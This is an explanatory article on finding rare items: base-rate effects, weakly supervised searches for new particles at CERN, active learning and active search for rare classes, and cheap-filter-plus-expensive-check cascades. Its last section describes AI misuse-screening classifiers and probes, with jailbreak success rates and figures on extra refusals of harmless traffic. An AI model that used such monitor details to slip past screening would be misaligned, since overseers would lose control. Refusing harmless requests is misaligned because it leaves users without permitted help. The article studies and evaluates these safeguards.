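The share of anomalies in the WSADBench tables ranges from 0.03% to almost 40%. In Pima, a set of health records, 35% of the people count as anomalies. Most of the image and text sets have about 5% because the researchers removed anomalies to reach that rate. Real rates are often much lower. Wheat and colleagues list a Bosch production line where 0.6% of 1.18 million parts were defective, and a set of 453 million hard-drive records with a failure rate of 1%. The rate for European card fraud is 0.015%.

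When anomalies become rarer but the items in each class otherwise stay the same, AUROC does not change, but precision falls. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the anomalies with a precision of 90% on a data set where 5% of the items are anomalies. Its false-positive rate is then 0.47%, and its precision on card payments would be 2.5%. If it had the same recall and precision on a data set with 35% anomalies, its precision on card payments would be 0.25%.

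With two features, the best possible detector in the factory simulation finds 92.6% of the faults at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the simulated test data, where half the items are faulty, 99% of its alarms are correct, but at the Bosch fault rate, even this detector's alarms would be correct only 36% of the time.

Benchmarks of the usual size are also too small for classes this rare. At the rate of European card fraud, a data set of 10,000 payments would contain one or two frauds, and a test set with 1,000 frauds would need nearly seven million payments.

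## What have particle physicists learned from searching for signals nobody has seen?

Particle colliders produce enough data to test methods at very low base rates. CMS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments at CERN's collider, searched for new particles in more than 20 million collisions that each produced a pair of energetic jets. The common class, or *background*, is collisions that known physics explains, and the rare class, or *signal*, would be collisions that made a new particle. Nobody has seen such a particle, so there are no labelled signal collisions to learn from.

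Physicists can simulate what collisions would look like if a particular new particle existed. In a *signal-injection test*, they mix a known number of these simulated collisions into the background, run the whole search and measure how much of the signal it recovers. They can then repeat the test with less and less signal until the search fails.

Physicists judge a search by how far the number of selected collisions exceeds the expected background. If B background collisions are expected, chance makes the count vary by about √B, so S signal collisions produce an excess of S/√B standard deviations, written σ. By convention, a discovery needs 5σ. For example, 360 signal collisions among 90,000 background ones give only 1.2σ. A selection that keeps half the signal and 1% of the background leaves 180 among 900, which is 6σ. The gain, called the *significance improvement*, is recall divided by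 the square root of the false-positive rate, here 0.5/√0.01 = 5. It depends mostly on the collisions the classifier scores highest, so a classifier with a good AUROC may not improve a search.

### Learning from two mixtures

*Classification without labels*, which Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler proposed in 2017, trains a classifier to separate two unlabelled samples that contain different shares of signal. Let f₁ and f₂ be these shares, and let p_S and p_B be the densities of signal and background. The best score for separating the samples rises with the ratio of their densities. Dividing top and bottom by p_B turns this ratio into a function of the likelihood ratio L = p_S/p_B:

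$$\frac{f_1\,p_S+(1-f_1)\,p_B}{f_2\,p_S+(1-f_2)\,p_B}=\frac{f_1L+1-f_1}{f_2L+1-f_2}$$

Its slope with respect to L is (f₁ − f₂)/(f₂L + 1 − f₂)², which is positive whenever f₁ is larger than f₂. The score therefore ranks collisions in the same order as a perfect classifier trained on labelled signal and background, even if f₁ and f₂ are unknown. When f₂ = 0, this is the comparison of unlabelled data with known common items that Blanchard and colleagues studied, and when f₁ = 1, it is positive-unlabelled learning.

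The formula assumes unlimited data. Suppose that 1% of the first sample is signal, the second is pure background, and a collision has features 50 times as probable under signal as under background. Those features are then 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 = 1.49 times as probable in the first sample as in the second. A classifier trained on equal numbers from both samples should give this collision a score of 0.60, and a collision that cannot be signal a score of 0.50. If it were trained on equal numbers of labelled signal and background collisions, the two scores would be 0.98 and 0.

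Noise can easily hide such a small contrast. Suppose 0.1% of the background falls in the part of feature space where L is 50. With 100,000 collisions in each sample, the pure sample has about 100 there and the mixed one about 149. Chance produces differences of around 16, so this excess is about three standard deviations. But the classifier has to search the whole feature space, and among a thousand patches of that size, chance alone would produce about one excess as large.

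### Where the two samples come from

Physicists usually get two such samples by sorting collisions by mass. If a heavy particle decays into two jets, the combined mass of the jets is close to the mass of the particle, so signal collisions pile up around one mass, while the number of background collisions falls smoothly as mass increases. Physicists take a window of masses as the first sample and the collisions on either side as the second, and train a classifier to tell the two apart using other properties of the jets. They then select the highest-scoring collisions and check whether more of them fall in the window than a smooth curve through the neighbouring masses predicts. Since nobody knows the particle's mass, they repeat this for many windows. Each classifier scores only collisions it was not trained on.

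As in the comparison that Blanchard and colleagues studied, the common items, here background collisions, must look the same in both samples apart from their mass. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, review the theory and practice of these methods and warn that any mismatch in the background typically dominates training, because the signal share is so small. If the share is 0.1%, the classifier cannot distinguish a region with L = 50 from one where the background is about 5% denser inside the window. It may then favor background collisions from the window and create a bump where no particle exists.

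The CMS team saw the problem in simulated background, where their classifier strongly distorted the mass distribution until they weighted the training jets so that both samples had the same momentum distribution. Other methods build a better second sample by learning how the jet properties change with mass outside the window, extending the trend into the window and generating artificial background there.

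ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment, used two methods of this kind in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025). The researchers tested the search on simulated background, on real collisions from a region where they expected little signal, and on artificial collisions generated by a model trained on a small random part of the data. One of the eight mass windows failed, so they dropped it. According to Amram and colleagues, the artificial collisions revealed a bias that the other tests had not fully shown.

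### How much signal the method needs

An autoencoder trained on background recognises signal equally well however much of it the data contain, while a classifier trained on mixed samples improves as signal becomes more common. In *Comparing Weak- and Unsupervised Methods for Resonant Anomaly Detection*, Collins, Martín-Ramiro and colleagues (2021) measured how common signal must be for the classifier to do better. They simulated collisions that produce a particle with a mass of 3,500 GeV (a proton's is about 1 GeV), which decays into two lighter particles, and added between 175 and 730 of these collisions to about 537,000 background ones.

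When the lighter particles had masses of 500 GeV, the AUROCs of the mixed-sample classifier and the autoencoder crossed at about three signal collisions per thousand background ones in the window. With more signal, the mixed-sample classifier's AUROC rose above 0.90 and approached the 0.98 of a fully supervised classifier, but with no signal it had nothing useful to learn. At 4 signal collisions per thousand, the mixed-sample method raised the excess to 7.6σ in one run and the autoencoder raised it to 4.1σ. At 2.4 per thousand, the autoencoder did better, reaching 3.1σ compared with 2.6σ for the mixed-sample method. Without any selection, the expected excess was only about 1.2σ at the higher signal level and 0.7σ at the lower.

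These figures probably overstate the autoencoder's advantage when there is little signal. Even with no signal in the data, its selection produced excesses of 0.6σ to 1.1σ because it changed the shape of the mass distribution. Collins and colleagues also chose its ten input features because they performed well, which is harder to do in a search for an unknown particle.

The autoencoder failed in a different way when the lighter particles had masses of 300 GeV. It gave heavy jets high anomaly scores because they are rare in the background, and some heavy background jets scored higher than the signal. Its AUROC was still fairly good, but when signal was scarce, selecting the most anomalous collisions did not raise the excess. The even-spread condition did not hold, because the signal lay where background was fairly common. The mixed-sample method found each kind of signal once there was enough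 of it.

### Five methods on the same collisions

CMS ran five methods in one search and compared them in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025). For one comparison, the researchers simulated a 3,000 GeV particle that decays into two 170 GeV particles, each of which produces a jet with two cores, or *prongs*. They added just enough signal for a search without anomaly selection to rule it out. The last column gives each method's recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

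| Method | What it learns from | Signal found |
|---|---|---|
| VAE-QR, an autoencoder | Background-like jets | 12% |
| CWoLa Hunting | The mass window against its neighbours, one jet at a time | Almost none |
| Tag N' Train | The same, after an autoencoder's score for one jet has sorted the other | Nearly 40% |
| CATHODE | The mass window against generated background, both jets together | 50% |
| QUAK | Simulated background and simulated examples of several possible signals | 50% |

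CWoLa Hunting is the simplest version of classification without labels, so that idea produced both one of the best results and the worst. Every method found between 20% and 40% of a more complicated signal, whose jets had three prongs each. The methods often picked different collisions. CWoLa Hunting found only 4% of the two-prong signal that CATHODE found, and the researchers suggest that combining methods could produce a stronger search.

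They also ran the complete search on simulated data with different amounts of signal. For both signals, all the methods were more sensitive than a search with no selection. By contrast, a standard rule for two-prong jets helped with the two-prong signal but did worse than no selection on the three-prong one. A version of QUAK given simulations of the exact signal did best on both, reaching 5σ with much less signal than the other methods needed.

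Not knowing the signal considerably reduced the search's sensitivity. The researchers trained supervised classifiers on labelled examples of each signal, using the same inputs as the anomaly methods. The significance improvement from these classifiers was two to eight times as large as the sensitivity improvement the anomaly methods gave the real search. Differences in how the two figures are calculated explain at most about 30% of the gap. Amram and colleagues add that for several harder signals no anomaly method did better than a search without selection, although for some other signals the gain was as large as sixfold.

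### What the searches found

Neither experiment found a new particle. The CMS search, *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (2024), covered masses from 1,800 to 6,000 GeV and saw no significant excess. The largest excess in the ATLAS search was 1.26σ, which is unremarkable given how many windows and settings it covered. An injection test makes the ATLAS result more informative. When the researchers added enough signal to produce a 3σ excess in a perfect search without selection, their methods reported more than 3σ for most of the signals they tried.

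The CMS team couldn't show that the method works on real data by looking for a particle nobody has found, so it also looked for one physicists already know, the top quark. Top quarks are usually produced in pairs, and collisions that produced them made up about 1% of those in the relevant range of jet masses. The researchers randomly labeled the two jets in each collision first and second, used the mass of the first to define the two samples, and trained the classifier only on the second. The two jets' properties are largely unrelated in background collisions, so the classifier couldn't use the second jet to tell which sample those collisions came from.

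Top quarks stood out at more than 10σ in the 0.1% of collisions with the most anomalous second jets. The best model's significance improvement was only about 15% below that of a supervised classifier. However, the classifier learned nothing useful when the mass window ran from 65 to 150 GeV, which misses the top quark's mass of about 175 GeV, so a search for an unknown particle would have to try many windows. The signal was also far more common than those in the injection tests of Collins and colleagues, whose share was below 1%.

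### Features that carry no information

Someone looking for an unknown signal doesn't know which measurements will reveal it, so they have a reason to include many. But most of those measurements will be irrelevant to any particular signal, and irrelevant measurements make a weak contrast harder to find in a mixed sample. Just two extra features had this effect in the CMS comparison, where a variant of CATHODE with scores for the presence of bottom quarks did better on signals that contain them and worse on the others.

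Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023), in *Back to the Roots*, compared boosted decision trees with neural networks on a simulated window of about 120,000 background collisions and 772 signal collisions. With four useful features, the trees reached a significance improvement of 15, and the network did slightly worse. A fully supervised classifier's improvement was only about two points higher. Adding five features of pure random noise reduced the network's best improvement to below 4. The trees still did significantly better than random with 50 noise features.

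A tree splits one feature at a time, so it can ignore a useless feature. A fully connected network treats every direction in feature space alike and has to learn which ones matter. To test this explanation, Finke and colleagues rotated the data, making each new feature a mixture of the original ones. The trees' best improvement halved, and with three noise features added before the rotation they did no better than chance. The network lost only a little. The advantage of trees therefore depends on each measurement being meaningful on its own. It also depends on the kind of tree, since random forests and AdaBoost lost much more than modern boosted trees when there were ten noise features.

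Because the trees were robust to noise, the researchers could give them 56 features describing the jets, which raised the significance improvement from 15 to about 40. More importantly, the trees needed about 500 signal collisions to reach an improvement of 15 with four features, but fewer than half as many with 56.

The amount of signal required also depends on the amount of background. For a given S/√B, the trees' improvement was nearly the same whatever the size of the data set. If 500 signal collisions are enough among 120,000, about 1,000 should be enough among 480,000, which is twice the number but half the share. More signal is needed because, without labels, extra background adds noise that hides it. When labels are available, Wang found that the number of rare items determines the precision and extra common items do no harm.

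All these results assume that the second sample contains perfect background. Finke and colleagues assumed this to isolate the effect of the classifier, and left tests with background estimated from real data to later work. More features would make the background harder to estimate accurately, so part of the gain may disappear in a real search.

### Between theory and practice

Amram and colleagues cite a proof that no statistical test has power against every possible alternative, so even a search described as "model-agnostic" will miss some signals. Using a mass window also means assuming that the signal falls within a narrow range of masses, because a signal spread over a wide range would appear in both samples.

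Their advice on choosing a method depends mainly on how well researchers can describe the background. If they can describe it accurately, for example with a reliable simulation, they should test directly whether the whole data set differs from it. If they can only construct an approximate background sample, they should train a classifier to distinguish that sample from the data. Anomaly detectors are for cases where neither is possible, or where each item has to be judged as it arrives. Simulations of jets are not accurate enough for the direct test, so the advice for jets is usually to train a classifier.

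The same approach could work outside physics wherever two samples differ only in how many rare items they contain. Astronomers already use it to look for streams of stars. Such samples are hard to find in most other searches because the common items usually differ too.

Significance is also easy to overstate. Searching more windows makes it more likely that one will show an excess by chance. Using the same collisions to train the selection and to look for a bump can also amplify a random fluctuation, even when each classifier scores only collisions it hasn't seen. Amram and colleagues say that physicists have not yet agreed on a practical way to correct for this. They recommend confirming any excess with a search designed for that signal on separate data. When no new data will arrive, they suggest holding back 20% to 50% of the collisions.

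They also worry that researchers who develop a method while looking at a fixed set of simulated signals may tune it to those signals. For future searches, they propose that someone outside the team choose additional signals and reveal them only after the method is final.

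## How should labelling effort be spent when the aim is to find rare items?

In most searches for rare items, someone can examine an item and find out whether it is one of them. A fraud investigator can phone the cardholder, for example. Searches for new particles are an exception, because nobody can tell from a single collision whether a new particle produced it. Where labels can be obtained, each one takes effort, so the searcher has to decide which items to label.

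Suppose one item in 10,000 is rare and somebody needs 20 rare examples, perhaps to train a classifier. Labelling items at random takes 200,000 labels on average. If a model ranks the items and 5% of the top 400 are rare, labelling those 400 is enough. The blog post *active learning for positive examples* (2013) assumes that a person can look at 250 items in half an hour. At that speed, labelling at random takes 400 hours and labelling the top 400 takes 48 minutes.

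Producing a list like this takes a good model, even though 19 of every 20 items on it can be wrong. In a collection of a million, the top 400 would have to include 20 of the 100 rare items and only 380 of the 999,900 common ones. If the scores of both classes followed normal curves with the same spread, this would require an AUROC of about 0.96. In a collection of ten million with 1,000 rare items, about 0.91 would be enough, because the searcher still needs only 20 rare items, which are now the top-scoring 2% of them rather than the top 20%.

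### Why asking about doubtful items stalls

In *active learning*, a model trained on the labels so far picks the next batch of items for a person to label, then trains again with the new labels. The most common rule, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the items whose scores are closest to 0.5. When the classes are balanced, these items lie along the decision boundary, and their labels show where it should run.

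A model that has seen few rare items often gives every item a low score, so it has no boundary between rare and common items. The items closest to 0.5 are then the highest-scoring ones, ranked on almost no evidence. If they all turn out to be common, the model still can't locate the rare items, and the next batch is no better.

Attenberg and Provost ran into this problem while building filters to keep advertisements off objectionable web pages, as they describe in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), published as *Why label when you can search?* (2010). Some of their categories make up between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million. In one experiment, they thinned out the science pages in a web directory until other pages outnumbered them 10,000 to 1. After 10,000 labels, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find any science pages.

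Active learning can also find some kinds of rare item and miss others. In a newsgroup dataset with 80 common posts for every rare one, uncertainty sampling improved the model quickly at first, then barely at all for a long time. The remaining rare posts were in parts of feature space where the model classified everything as common with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling selected them for labelling only after it had run out of less certain items.

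Attenberg and Provost suggest paying people to search for rare examples, for instance with a search engine. On their newsgroup data, searching was better value than uncertainty sampling until finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. In their own work, finding an example cost about twice as much as labelling one for the first few hundred pages. The best results came from searching until the model stopped improving much and then switching to uncertainty sampling. But they simulated the searchers by drawing rare items at random from labelled data, whereas real searchers find what their search terms describe and may miss the same kinds of item every time.

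In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested what happens after a one-sided search of this kind. Their rare class was hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a set of social media comments. Each run started with 50 hateful comments about Muslims and 50 other comments, then added 1,000 labels in ten rounds. After each round they retrained the classifier, a small language model called DistilRoBERTa.

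| How the comments were chosen | Rare comments found | Of these, about other religions | Recall, Muslims | Recall, other religions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 12 (expected) | about 8 (expected) | 49% | 17% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 69 | 27 | 10% | 2% |
| Discriminative active learning | 101 | 94 | 53% | 55% |

*Discriminative active learning* trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the unlabelled comments that least resemble the labelled ones. It doesn't use the first classifier's predictions, so it can still pick hate speech about other religions that the first classifier confidently labels harmless. This can't fully explain its performance, because another method that looks for unfamiliar comments without using the predictions did no better than random sampling.

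Even with the best method, precision stayed below 20%. In the biased runs, only about 10% of the unlabelled comments that the classifier flagged as hateful were hateful. That is about seven times the base rate, so the predictions would save a moderator a lot of reading, but they would be poor labels. The stall also depends on the task. When the rare class was news about world affairs and sport, with a base rate of 1%, uncertainty sampling started with only world news and reached 90% recall on sport.

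Uncertainty sampling found more than five times as many hateful comments as random sampling but produced a worse classifier. The best examples to label for collecting rare items can therefore differ from the best ones for training a classifier.

### One example of every kind

Sometimes the searcher wants to know what kinds of rare item there are. Pelleg and Moore describe an astronomer with a sky survey in which one object in 1,000 is strange, but 99% of the strange ones are uninteresting, such as satellite trails. An expert who has seen one satellite trail can recognise the others, so one example of each kind is worth more than many examples of the same kind. Their loop has four steps:

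1. Fit a *mixture model*, which describes the data as a sum of overlapping clusters, to all the items.
2. Choose a few dozen items to show the expert.
3. Have the expert put each one in a category, adding new categories where necessary.
4. Fit the model again with those labels fixed, and return to step 2.

Choosing the items in step 2 is the difficult part. Items that fit the whole model badly are often noise. In Pelleg and Moore's simulations, choosing items that could belong to several clusters did worse than choosing at random, because such items lie between clusters the model already has and seldom belong to a new one.

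Their own rule, *interleave*, goes through the clusters in turn, each time taking the item that fits worst among those that belong mainly to that cluster. This helps when a small group lies where two large clusters overlap. Both large clusters add density there, so the total density looks ordinary, but the group stands out against either cluster alone. One extra cluster covers the whole space evenly to catch items that fit none of the others, and the method takes 20 items from it for every one it takes from each of the other clusters.

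In a survey of 1.4 million sky objects, the rarest class had 24 members. With Interleave, the expert had to label about 250 objects before seeing one of them, whereas labelling at random would have taken about 58,000 on average. But on a noisy set of abalone (shellfish) measurements, random choice seemed best in the long run.

He and Carbonell (2007), in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, look for sudden changes in density instead of low density. Their method suits a rare class that forms a tight cluster inside the common class, and it needs a rough estimate of the base rate π:

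1. Multiply π by the number of items to estimate how many are rare, K. Find the distance from each item to its Kth nearest neighbour. The smallest of these distances, r, is a rough size for the rare cluster.
2. For each item i, count the items within distance r. Call this count n_i.
3. Give each item a score equal to the largest drop in the count between it and any item j within distance tr, starting with t = 1:

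$$s_i = \max_{j\,:\,d(i,j)\,\le\, t r}\,(n_i - n_j)$$

4. Label the item with the highest score. If it is common, increase t by one, leave out the items already labelled and score the rest again.

If the common class thins out gradually, its counts differ little between neighbouring points, so the largest drops occur at the rare cluster. In an example with 1,000 common items and 10 rare ones, the method found a rare item with its third label, while interleave needed 35 labels and random choice 101. To find all 20 classes in the abalone data, the method needed 125 labels, against 280 for interleave and 483 for random choice. An estimate of π that was 10% too low required only one more label. But scattered rare items cause no sudden drop for the method to detect.

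### As many as possible

A fraud investigator wants to find as many fraudsters as possible, and an accurate model is useful only if it helps her find more. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) calls this problem *active search* and works out the best strategy for a fixed number of labels.

With one label left, the best choice is the item most likely to be rare, but a less likely item can be better when more labels remain. Suppose two payments were made by the same person, so either both are fraudulent (probability 30%) or neither is. A third, unrelated payment has a 40% probability of fraud, and an investigator can check two payments. If she checks the unrelated payment first, she finds 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 frauds on average. If she starts with one of the pair, she checks the other when the first is fraudulent and the unrelated payment when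 it isn't, and she finds 2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 on average.

Garnett and colleagues prove that looking further ahead can be better by any factor, for suitably arranged items. In their test on real data, the gain was modest. They searched 38,079 scientific papers for the 2,198 (5.8%) that had appeared at one machine-learning conference, starting from one known example. With 500 labels, always choosing the most likely paper found 167 on average, looking two labels ahead found 180, looking three ahead found 187, and random choice found 29. Choosing a single paper by looking three labels ahead took 15 seconds with a shortcut that rules out hopeless candidates, and would have taken about 146 days without it. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) extends the theory to items chosen in batches.

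All these methods score every unlabelled item in each round, which is slow when there are billions. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, score only items similar to those already labelled. They compute an embedding of every image once and build an index for quickly finding any image's nearest neighbours. The search starts with five known rare images and 95 common ones, and takes the 100 nearest neighbours of each as candidates. In each round, a logistic regression trained on the labelled images scores the candidates, a person labels the 100 most likely to be rare, and the nearest neighbours of those 100 become candidates too.

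This method was tested on 639,906 photographs from the ImageNet collection, one class at a time, with base rates from 0.11% to 0.20%. With 2,000 labels per class, the search found 74.2% of the rare photographs while scoring only 6% of the collection, compared with 74.5% when everything was scored. The average class has about 1,280 photographs, so nearly half the labels went to rare ones, whereas 2,000 random labels would have found about four. Uncertainty sampling found only 57% of the rare photographs but produced equally good classifiers.

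On a larger collection, where the base rates ranged from 0.002% to 0.088%, recall was about 35%. The method did well on classes whose images lie close together, such as monster trucks, and worse on classes whose images are scattered, such as "electric blue". On ten billion images, it found about a hundred times as many rare images as random sampling while scoring less than 0.1% of the collection.

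### Starting with no examples

Finding the first five examples of a rare class can take more labels than the rest of the search. At a base rate of one in 10,000, finding them by random sampling takes 50,000 labels on average. An anomaly detector needs no labelled examples, so it can choose the first items to label.

Bar, Hirschorn and colleagues (2024), in *Sifting through the haystack*, did this for biologists who study rare animal behaviours in long recordings. They trained a normalizing flow on unlabelled clips, using the positions of points on the animal's body or readings from a motion sensor. A person then reviewed some of the clips that the model scored as most anomalous and picked out the behaviours of interest. The researchers added an equal number of clips with near-average anomaly scores, labelled them common without looking at them, and trained a classifier on both groups.

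They tried budgets of 30 to 1,000 reviewed clips and reduced the share of rare behaviours in the training data, in some tests to about 0.01%. The table gives their estimates of the classifier's AUPRC for 200 reviewed clips, averaged over all levels of rarity. The test data kept their original mix, so ranking clips at random would give an AUPRC of about the share in the second column.

| Recordings | Share of rare clips | Random clips reviewed | Anomalous clips reviewed |
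|---|---|---|---|
| Fish larvae hunting | 12% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Fish larvae in laboratory tests | 4.3% | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Meerkats | 5.6% | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Bar and colleagues reported an average improvement of 70% over random sampling. The improvement was largest when the behaviour made up 1% of the clips or less. Above that, random sampling finds enough examples, and it also finds rare behaviours that look ordinary, which the detector doesn't select. The improvement was smallest for the hunting larvae, whose rare movements often differed from the common ones only in the eyes. A classifier trained on fully labelled data averaged 0.97, so 200 well-chosen labels are a start, but more would still help.

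For text, a language model can write the first examples of the rare class. *SYNAPSE-G* (Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts this way, then finds the real texts with the most similar embeddings and asks a person or another model to label them. The texts found to be in the rare class become starting points for the next round. Google has used the method for content policies with few or no labelled violations. On film reviews, 10% of which were in the rare class, the best F1 from a single round was below 0.6. Most searches have a base rate far below 10%, so this result is weak evidence of how the method performs at one in 10,000.

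Common items labelled during the search for rare ones are still useful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) studies *probes*, small classifiers that take as input the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes a text. With one to ten rare examples, training the best probes on many common examples, rather than only as many as there were rare ones, raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on two data sets. With 50 to 150 rare examples, the gain almost disappeared.

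### A cheap filter and a dearer check

Some searches require judging every item as it arrives. Having people or large models check everything is too expensive, so a cheap filter checks each item first and passes on only those it flags.

The earlier detector flags 10,089 items in a million to find 90 of the 100 rare ones. Suppose a second, expensive check with the same recall (90%) and false-positive rate (1%) examines only the flagged items. If the two make mistakes independently, 81 rare items and 100 common ones pass both. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, recall falls from 90% to 81%, and the second check runs on only 1% of the items.

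According to *Agentic Security* (2026), when the two stages' errors are independent within each class, their recalls multiply and so do their false-positive rates. But if the second check repeats the filter's mistake on a tenth of the wrongly flagged items, about 1,090 common items pass instead of 100, and precision is 7%. If it repeats every mistake, it removes none of the wrongly flagged items. *Agentic Security* warns that repeated mistakes are likely when both stages are the same language model with different instructions.

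AI companies use such filters to look for misuse in chatbot conversations. In Anthropic's first system for its chatbot Claude, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier read what the user wrote and another read the reply. According to *Exstill* (2026), which compares how laboratories screen their traffic, the system cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. It also made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of real traffic and took 23.7% more computing to run.

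Raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points adds 3,800 refusals per million conversations. If 100 of the million conversations were misuse and the filter stopped them all, only one in 38 of the extra refusals would be justified. In early experiments, Anthropic's researchers reduced false alarms by retraining the classifiers with more examples of the harmless topics they had wrongly blocked.

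Anthropic's next system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), has two stages. A probe that reads Claude's internal activations screens all traffic. Whatever it flags goes to a stronger classifier, which judges the reply together with the question, and the final decision combines the scores from both stages. To compare designs, the researchers set each one to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. Fixing the false-positive rate this way prevents a design from looking better just by refusing more.

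Google's design, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), also starts with a probe but has two thresholds. The probe classifies cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies the rest. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which raises the cost.

The second stage can easily cost more than the filter. If the filter passes on a share b of the items, this happens when one check costs more than 1/b times as much as one run of the filter. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of screening web requests for attacks, estimates that running a small model on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year, or 0.0025 cents per request. If that model passes on 5% of the traffic, the second stage is more expensive when each check costs more than 0.05 cents.

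A cheaper filter saves money but limits recall, because the rare items it drops never reach the second stage. *Escalate or Close* tested several filters in front of the small model on a type of attack missing from the training data. Each filter passed on the 20% of requests it ranked highest. The small model alone caught 99% of these attacks. With a simple model of short text fragments in front, the two stages together caught 19%, and with a small language model in front they caught 79%. A set of rules that scored how unusual each request was, built without any examples of attacks, kept 97%. But those rules gave most login-bypass attacks the same score as ordinary traffic, and the system using them caught only 29% of that kind.
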